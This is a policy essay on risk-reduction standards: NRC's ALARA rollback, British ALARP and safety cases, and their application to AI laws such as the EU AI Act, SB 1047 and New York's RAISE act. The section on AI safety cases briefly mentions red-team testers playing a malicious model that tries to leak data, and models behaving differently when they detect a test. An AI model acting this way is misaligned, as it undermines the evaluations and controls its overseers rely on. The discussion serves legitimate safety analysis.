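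The public limit would stay at 0.1 rem (100 mrem), although operators could apply for a higher one in specific cases. Below 25 mrem a year, they would not have to consider further reductions. At 25 mrem and above, they could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce the dose. The NRC would also raise the standard level for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 mrem a year. It estimates that someone exposed at that level for 70 years would have a risk of fatal cancer of about 9 in 10,000 from the emissions, up from about 4 in 10,000. David Garmon of the NRC's staff said plants would still have to monitor and record emissions down to zero, according to ASNT (2026), a society for industrial testing. The 25 mrem level would determine when plants have to report their emissions.

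In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the change, arguing that engineers know what the regulator expects when the steps are fixed, while ALARA had created an "open-ended expectation" of further reduction. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors, but told McDermott that companies designing smaller reactors could move faster with clearer rules.

### Objections to the proposal

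The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the NRC accepts the science but rejects what follows from it. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, said the rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. In March, Lyman had criticised the NRC for skipping the usual document setting out the technical basis for its changes, an omission he thought could make the changes vulnerable in court.

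It is uncertain how much doses would rise. The NRC expects its remaining rules and industry habits to keep doses low. Bahadori doubts that public doses will stay low without ALARA, because current ALARA levels are well below 25 mrem. For wastewater, operators now aim for 3 mrem a year, but under the proposal they would have to act only at 25 mrem.

For workers, the concern is how much risk the limit itself allows. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that receiving 5 rem every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. The NRC's coefficient, which counts only deaths, gives an increase of about 10 percentage points for 40 years at the limit. The federal workplace safety agency treats an exposure that causes one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. Few workers receive close to 5 rem a year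 today, but ALARA is one reason for that, so current doses are a poor guide to what workers would receive without it.

Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports moving to graded rules but disputes several details. She would monitor individual workers from 100 mrem rather than 500. She also objects that the NRC would allow higher doses in single years without setting a lifetime limit. LNT supports this objection, because if only cumulative dose matters, a low-dose year can offset a high-dose one, but all 40 years of exposure should count, not only the last five. Martinez told Nuclear News that some of the changes may be "just a different type of subjectivity", since someone still has to choose the steps and decide which costs to include.

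Positions on ALARA do not follow party lines exactly. Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat, called ending it "reckless", while Jake Auchincloss, also a Democrat, has shown interest in revisiting it.

### Status of the final rule

Public comments closed on 31 August, after the NRC had refused requests for more time. The NRC must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, according to ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed the final rule for 23 November 2026, but the agency does not appear to have issued it by early December. The proposal came out 11 weeks later than planned, and a similar delay would move the final rule to February 2027. Until then, ALARA remains binding on the NRC's licensees, though no longer at the Energy Department.

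### Fixed steps for a risk with no safe dose

A regulator can accept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and still use thresholds to decide when duties apply. The NRC sets a threshold of 100 mrem for its training requirement without claiming that lower doses are safe. The requirement has to start somewhere, and a fixed number lets operators plan and inspectors check compliance.

Rules that rely on steps alone can miss cheap dose reductions between the steps. Suppose the ten workers in the shielding example now each receive 400 mrem a year, and the shielding would cut that to 200 mrem. Both doses lie between 100 and 500 mrem, so the same steps apply before and after. If the shielding costs $50,000, it is worth about twice its price, so ALARA would require it even though the steps would not.

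The NRC plans to address this gap with guidance saying that operators may decline a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem. The proposal is less clear about whether they must adopt a measure that costs less. If they must, most of ALARA would remain in practice though not in name, with a fixed price replacing an open-ended judgement. If the test only protects operators who decline expensive measures, they could leave out the $50,000 shielding.

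## The British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable

In Britain the duty to reduce risk covers almost every employer, not only those who handle radiation. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually call this duty ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers that the same tests apply to both terms. The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so its meaning comes mainly from a 1949 coal-mining case.

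### Edwards and gross disproportion

A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. In 1949 the Court of Appeal replied that only the roads that needed support mattered, and it found for the widow.

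In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must do this weighing before any accident.

The word "gross" makes the British duty stricter in form than ALARA. One argument for the extra strictness is that the employer weighs the cost against the risk and has an interest in overstating the cost.

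It is less certain whether the law requires "gross" disproportion at all. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a prosecution. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton.

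### A duty between two lines

Edwards leaves open whether some risks are too high to accept under any circumstances, and whether others are too small to require action. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the framework to all industries in 2001, in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The framework has three bands, with approximate boundaries expressed as a person's annual risk of death.

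| Band | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | Between the two lines | Between the two lines | Reduce the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The duty still applies, but regulators do not normally press for more |

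The duty is continuous between the two lines. The upper line works roughly as a limit, although HSE set it as policy and Parliament has not enacted it. Below the lower line, inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere, but the line does not mark a safe level, and an employer who sees a cheap improvement there still has to make it.

Suppose a measure would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 500 workers from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. It would avert 500 × 0.0001 × 20 = 1 expected death. If averting a death is worth £2 million and the employer must spend up to three times the benefit, the employer must adopt the measure if it costs £6 million or less.

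Both of those inputs are disputable. The £2 million is close to what British road-safety appraisals have used in recent years, while HSE's 2001 guidance used about £1 million. The factor of three is the highest that HSE suggested to the Sizewell inquiry for workers, but there is no official formula. Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice the factor is 10 at the top of the tolerable band and 1 at the bottom. A straight line between those points gives a factor of about 2.8 for workers at a risk of 2 in 10,000, which puts the ceiling at £5.6 million. If the factor instead rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in risk, it is about 7.9, and the ceiling is nearly £16 million.

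The value placed on a life can matter more than the multiplier. A British employer applying a factor of three would spend up to £6 million per life, or about $8 million at recent exchange rates. An American plant that spent only until costs equalled benefits could spend more, because the NRC's price for radiation dose implies $10.4 million per life.

Most employers never do this calculation. HSE generally expects them to start from "relevant good practice", meaning the established standards for controlling a given hazard. Fingleton found that even in the nuclear industry, a large majority of ALARP assessments consist of qualitative argument.

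### Who has to prove it

Under Edwards, the defendant must show the gross disproportion. Section 40 of the 1974 Act applies a similar rule in criminal trials, where the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer argued in 2002 that this violated the presumption of innocence, and the Court of Appeal disagreed. Putting the burden of proof on the company partly offsets its advantage in knowing what it could have done. A company that kept no record of the options it rejected will struggle to defend itself.

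The European Commission argued that the British duty breached a 1989 directive by giving employers an excuse based on cost. The directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and lets member states relax this only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in June 2007, in Case C-127/05. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive's aims. The ruling was narrow and did not endorse gross disproportion as the best test.

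In the most hazardous industries, companies have to make a *safety case* before they operate. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Nuclear operators write them, and Parliament extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A reactor operator might claim that a loss of cooling will not release dangerous amounts of radiation. To support this, it lists the ways cooling could fail, estimates how often each would happen, and shows that backup systems would prevent a dangerous release. It also has to list the further safeguards it considered and explain why it rejected them. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) test the argument against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and can withhold permission to proceed. ONR therefore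 needs no detailed rule for each type of pump or reactor, and a company with a new design can make its own case that the design is safe.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades.

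### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

Fingleton's taskforce, which reported in November 2025, made much the same complaint about ALARP that American critics make about ALARA. It accepted the principle but said that companies and inspectors had stressed "as low as" at the expense of "reasonably practicable", so ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet".

Its main example was a radiation target. ONR took HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and divided it by the risk of fatal cancer under the linear no-threshold model, 5 percent per sievert. The result is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year for anyone living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources. Officially, inspectors used the figure only to decide when to stop pressing for further reductions, but companies and regulators treated it as a target. ONR had also lowered some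 of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the risk had barely changed.

The taskforce described a reactor design whose developer added expensive air filters during regulatory assessment, which cut the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters lower a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by 5 in a billion. Even if 100,000 people each received the whole benefit for 60 years, the filters would avert 0.03 deaths. If averting a death is valued at £2 million and costs may reach 10 times the benefit, the duty would justify spending up to £600,000. An expensive filter system probably costs far more than that and so fails the Edwards test, in which case the fault would lie in how people applied ALARP rather than in the test.

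Fingleton says companies give in because they expect it to cost less than arguing. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued about earthquake protection for a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. These cases are hard to check because the taskforce did not cite the evidence behind them, partly to let contributors speak openly.

The taskforce recommended that the government itself define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, and direct regulators to treat risks in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to. It also wanted to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality, which could lower the ceiling in the example of the 500 workers from £6 million to about £2 million. Finally, it proposed considering whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Under the existing duty,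 only the company's own risks and sacrifices count, as the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) explains, so a reactor's climate benefits don't affect whether its owner has complied.

### The government's response

In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* promised to act on all 47 recommendations but softened some of them. The taskforce had wanted to drop the "grossly disproportionate" test, but the government would instead define the term in legislation after consulting industry and trade unions. An expert panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's bands, without changing the bands, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model.

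In draft principles published in July, ONR (2026) proposed to replace its safety objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. The level for people off site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. At 5 percent per sievert, the new level corresponds to a yearly risk of 5 in a million, five times HSE's line for broadly acceptable risk. ONR based the new level on likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured, not on a new estimate of the danger. The legal duty would still apply below that level, but inspectors would in most cases stop enforcing it there. The new level, equal to 10 millirem, is still stricter than the 25 millirem at which the NRC proposes to require American operators to consider reductions.

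The government is behind schedule. The panel was due to report by June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings when it published the draft. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that, according to the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly and the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. ONR planned to publish its final principles in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

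In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the case for reform, arguing that it rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, considers how much the changes might reduce regulatory independence.

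### Safety cases for frontier AI

Several groups of researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases before training or releasing their most capable models. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The paper also suggests that regulators commission an opposing "risk case", which might have helped with the Nimrod.

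The inability argument is the easiest to make today. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues drafted a template for arguing that a model would not unacceptably increase the risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. The argument weakens as models improve, and it holds only for the computing budget used in the tests.

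In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a control argument for models capable of harm. A team of testers plays a malicious model trying to leak data from its developer. If the safeguards stop the testers, the developer argues that the same safeguards would stop the real model. The argument depends on the testers being at least as good at the task as the model, which becomes harder to show as models overtake people.

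A nuclear safety case has force because an operator needs a licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse permission. An AI developer that writes a voluntary safety case and then approves it is judging its own work. AI would need a regulator with similar authority and enough technical staff to find flaws in a developer's argument.

That body would also need an agreed level of tolerable risk, and HSE's bands would not transfer directly. They limit the risk to each individual, which works when a hazard threatens a few thousand people near a plant. A yearly risk of death of one in a million for each person on Earth would be broadly acceptable under these bands, yet it amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents, under which a yearly chance above one in 5,000 of killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable. AI regulators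 would probably need a guideline closer to this one.

Nuclear engineers can estimate accident frequencies from decades of records on pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no comparable records, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Developers may still be able to make an ALARP argument without numbers, since most ALARP arguments in the nuclear industry are qualitative. But those arguments rely on good practice that engineers have settled over decades, and AI developers are still working out theirs.

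A nuclear reactor stays on one site with one operator, who must revise the safety case before making significant changes. Users can connect an AI model to new tools within days of its release, so its safety case would need to state which uses it covers, and the developer would have to withdraw the model if its argument for safety failed. A developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, so the safety case for such a model would have to cover everything people might later do with it.

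## AI laws that ask for reasonable risk reduction

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have drafted AI rules that resemble ALARA, using words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable" instead of a numerical limit. Europe's rule is law but does not apply yet. California's governor vetoed the state's bill, and New York repealed its rule soon after enacting it. The word "reasonable" comes from negligence law, where courts have had a test for it for decades.

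### The negligence test

People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, reasonable care requires the precaution when B < P × L.

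This version assumes that the precaution removes the risk entirely. If it only lowers the probability from P₁ to P₂, the precaution is required when B < (P₁ − P₂) × L. Suppose a filter on a model's answers about dangerous viruses would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $4 million a year, so a developer that refused to spend $1 million a year on it would be negligent, but one that refused to spend $10 million a year would not. The formula doesn't treat any level of risk as safe, because even a small risk justifies a cheap enough precaution. It is less strict than the British test of gross disproportion.

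According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, common-law courts consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and how much those precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. Courts seldom weigh these factors numerically. They mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between precaution and risk, and in some jurisdictions they require no precautions against insignificant risks.

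Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, infer from such cases that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what care was reasonable.

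### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to identify each system's risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. The Act identifies high-risk systems mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino traced this phrase to the law on medical devices, which does not require reductions that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal omitted that qualification. The Commission had already read the phrase strictly in 2010, when it objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard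 then ruled out economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

The strict wording had the advantage of warning companies against cutting corners and giving them less room to settle doubtful cases in favour of lower costs. But risk reduction has to stop somewhere, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected providers to copy the large technology companies if the law contained no principle for deciding where. Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI.

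The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". This would let a provider consider cost and lost usefulness, as governments do when they set speed limits above five kilometres an hour. It would also let the provider decide how much injury or discrimination other people should accept, even though it profits from accepting more. Fraser and Bello y Villarino still preferred the Parliament's approach, provided that regulators and affected groups helped make these judgements. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a possible compromise.

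The final text in the European Commission's *Article 9* combines several of these ideas. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users information. Providers must reduce those risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Parliament had qualified that judgement with the word "reasonably", which the final text omits there.

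Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may weigh cost. Another month of testing is almost always "technically feasible", so that phrase alone sets no limit on testing. However, Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" in meeting its requirements, which suggests that providers may consider cost. This is probably the better reading, because the alternative would repeat the confusion over medical devices. Article 9 also requires providers to test systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but does not supply any.

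Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union cite delays in preparing the technical standards that would help providers comply. Without those standards, it is difficult to start enforcing a duty to reach "acceptable" risk, because no one has worked out what the duty requires in practice.

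### Reasonable care in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in August, applied the language of negligence to catastrophes. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, along with some models built from them. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the bill was partly about marginal risk.

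An earlier draft of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Opponents said this meant proving that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the draft explicitly stated that it did not require certainty, but the misreading probably contributed to the switch to "reasonable care".

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so the standard would have risen for everyone as the leading developers improved, much as expectations rose under ALARA. No single factor was conclusive, so a court could still have found every developer at fault if all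 of them had been careless, as happened to the owners of tugs without radios.

Developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, but victims can usually sue only after they have suffered harm. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and seek penalties if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, that is $10 million, while the smallest cyberattack loss that counted as critical harm was $500 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which would have grown with the harm.

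The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step", Fortune (2024) reported. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt smaller developers. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed an earlier draft, arguing that developers could not foresee or block every misuse and that whoever intended the harm should be liable. A negligence standard partly meets this objection, because it does not require developers to take precautions against misuse they could not reasonably foresee or prevent.

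In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor, Newsom (2024), objected to which models the bill covered. He argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. He did not discuss the reasonable-care standard, so the veto provides little evidence about whether such a duty could work.

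### The ban on unreasonable risk in New York

New York's legislature passed a similar clause in 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by certain weapons or by an AI acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also have asked a court to block a release, according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026).

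It is unclear whether this ban set a limit on risk or a continuous duty to reduce it. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and a $10,000 safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by $50,000. If "unreasonable" means too high overall, and one in 10,000 is tolerable, the developer can release the model without the safeguard. If the word has its negligence meaning, the risk is unreasonable because the safeguard costs much less than the expected loss it would prevent.

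The ban and the related duty to install appropriate safeguards were the main parts of the bill that addressed how dangerous a model was, rather than documents and reports. The objection to them was that a developer could not know before a release what the attorney general would consider unreasonable. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill was more specific about misuse. It held a developer responsible for another person's actions only if the developer was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

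WAMC (2025) reported that industry lobbyists asked Hochul to remove the ban and she agreed. She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, and legislators only partly strengthened it, according to City & State New York (2025). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 as Chapter 96 (AI Law Wiki, 2026) and take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, using thresholds they define themselves. It does not ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. According to the opening findings, safety will still depend partly on developers taking "due care" that is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is almost a definition of a continuous duty, but the findings are not binding.

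### Pricing risk through liability and insurance

Under a negligence rule, a court decides which precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has to decide for itself which precautions are reasonable. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and can add three safeguards, one after another. The table shows how much each would reduce the developer's expected payments.

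| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the loss | Saving if the developer can pay in full | Saving if it can pay only $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | Falls from 1% to 0.6% | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Second | $2 million | Falls from 0.6% to 0.3% | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Third | $3 million | Falls from 0.3% to 0.2% | $1 million | $0.2 million |

A developer that can pay in full adds the first two safeguards and stops. Nobody has to set a threshold. If newer models could do more damage, the savings would grow and the third safeguard might become worthwhile.

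A developer with only $200 million would add none of these safeguards, because it would go bankrupt before paying most of a $1 billion loss. Large companies could pay $1 billion, but they couldn't cover the worst cases. At about $10 million per life, close to the value behind the NRC's price for radiation dose, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. Companies can also limit their liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, though SB 1047 would have let courts disregard corporate structures built to avoid liability.

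Liability alone also gives nuclear operators too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. An accident could cause damage well above that cap, and the operator would not be liable for the excess.

Liability is also weaker when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model. If they could prove which model was responsible in only a quarter of cases, every saving in the table would fall by three quarters, and the first safeguard would barely pay for itself. An attacker who combined answers from several models with published research might leave little evidence of what each source had contributed. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that harms could be attributed to their models. EU product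 liability law now covers software, but Miller and colleagues say that the burden of proving causation still prevents most claimants from obtaining remedies.

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly cost. If an insurer charges less when a developer adds safeguards, the developer has a reason to reduce risk before anything goes wrong. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Suppose ten developers each operate for five years without a catastrophe. At 95 percent confidence, those 50 years of combined experience rule out only a yearly risk above about 6 percent per developer. The fair yearly premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to about $60 million, and experience with older models may be a poor guide to the risk from the next one. An insurer can protect itself by capping its payouts or excluding catastrophes,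 but that leaves the developer without cover for the losses that matter most. Insurers could also judge how well a developer manages risk, as research cited by Kierans and colleagues suggests they increasingly do with nuclear operators.

### Judging care without a measure of risk

Courts can sometimes apply the negligence test without knowing how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer skips a $100,000 test that might have prevented a $1 billion loss. The test was worth running if it would have cut the chance of that loss by more than one in 10,000. Experts might disagree a hundredfold about the reduction, with estimates from one in 5,000 to one in 50, and the developer would still be negligent on every estimate. A $5 million safeguard would have to cut the chance by more than one in 200 to be worth its cost. That figure falls within the experts' range, so a court would have little basis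 for a decision.

Courts could probably enforce a duty of reasonable care against clear failures, such as skipping a cheap test that competitors run. They would struggle to decide whether a model with all the usual safeguards is still too dangerous to release, which a ban on unreasonable risk could require them to do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge doubts about how well judges can weigh trade-offs in complex designs. Damages also come too late to prevent the first catastrophe, and hindsight can then make an unlikely accident look predictable.

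Regulators can act before they know enough to write detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators currently lack that knowledge but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and adding more specific rules as safety methods mature. Principles are easier to adapt than rules, but they cost more to enforce and give developers less certainty. The proposal assumes that developers can cope with that uncertainty, and it depends on governments quickly building expertise.

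An AI regulator could rely on good practice, as Britain does, by comparing developers with one another, which SB 1047 would have had courts do. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If they all cut back on testing to release sooner, each would still compare well with the others, so the regulator would need its own view of how much testing is enough.

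## The European Union's 10^25 line

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before it can judge how much testing is enough. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to make this decision for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The provider of a model above the threshold (usually its developer) must assess and reduce systemic risk for as long as the model is in use. Although the threshold is a fixed cutoff, some of the duties above it grow with the risk.

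### How a model enters and leaves the category

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities, which the law presumes of models above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

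The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold to determine which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the law, but they do not bind providers.

| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None of those below |
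| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation below 10^25 FLOP, but not above it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and, if the estimate is over the threshold, to give notice before training ends. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider has to keep counting, because any further training it does after release adds to the same total.

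The provider can argue that its model is an exception, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot argue that safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties. A model with very low residual risk can therefore still belong in the category.

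Below the threshold, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The law can therefore cover a small but dangerous model, though only after officials have noticed it and made the case for designating it, whereas the duties begin automatically for models above the threshold.

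Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, the Commission expects the standard to rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that can help someone plan a cyberattack might have been among the most advanced in 2024. A few years later, its provider might show that it has fallen far behind and remove it from the category, although it is just as capable as before. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission suggests this could be justified because society may adapt to more advanced models. An old model also adds little marginal risk if attackers can use better ones. But better models may arrive before defenders have caught up with the old one.

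### Counting the operations

For common language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over.

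A provider can instead calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each reach a combined 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

Either estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25. If two models' training compute differs by 2 percent and they lie on opposite sides of the threshold, an honest count may not show which one is above it.

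Providers generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training material that another model has produced. If a model writes 100 examples and the provider keeps only the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers do not count compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments, or training a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation.

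That last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens for a smaller model, which takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. The smaller model has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including these, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its official total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the threshold, although much of its ability may come from a parent trained with almost five times the threshold.

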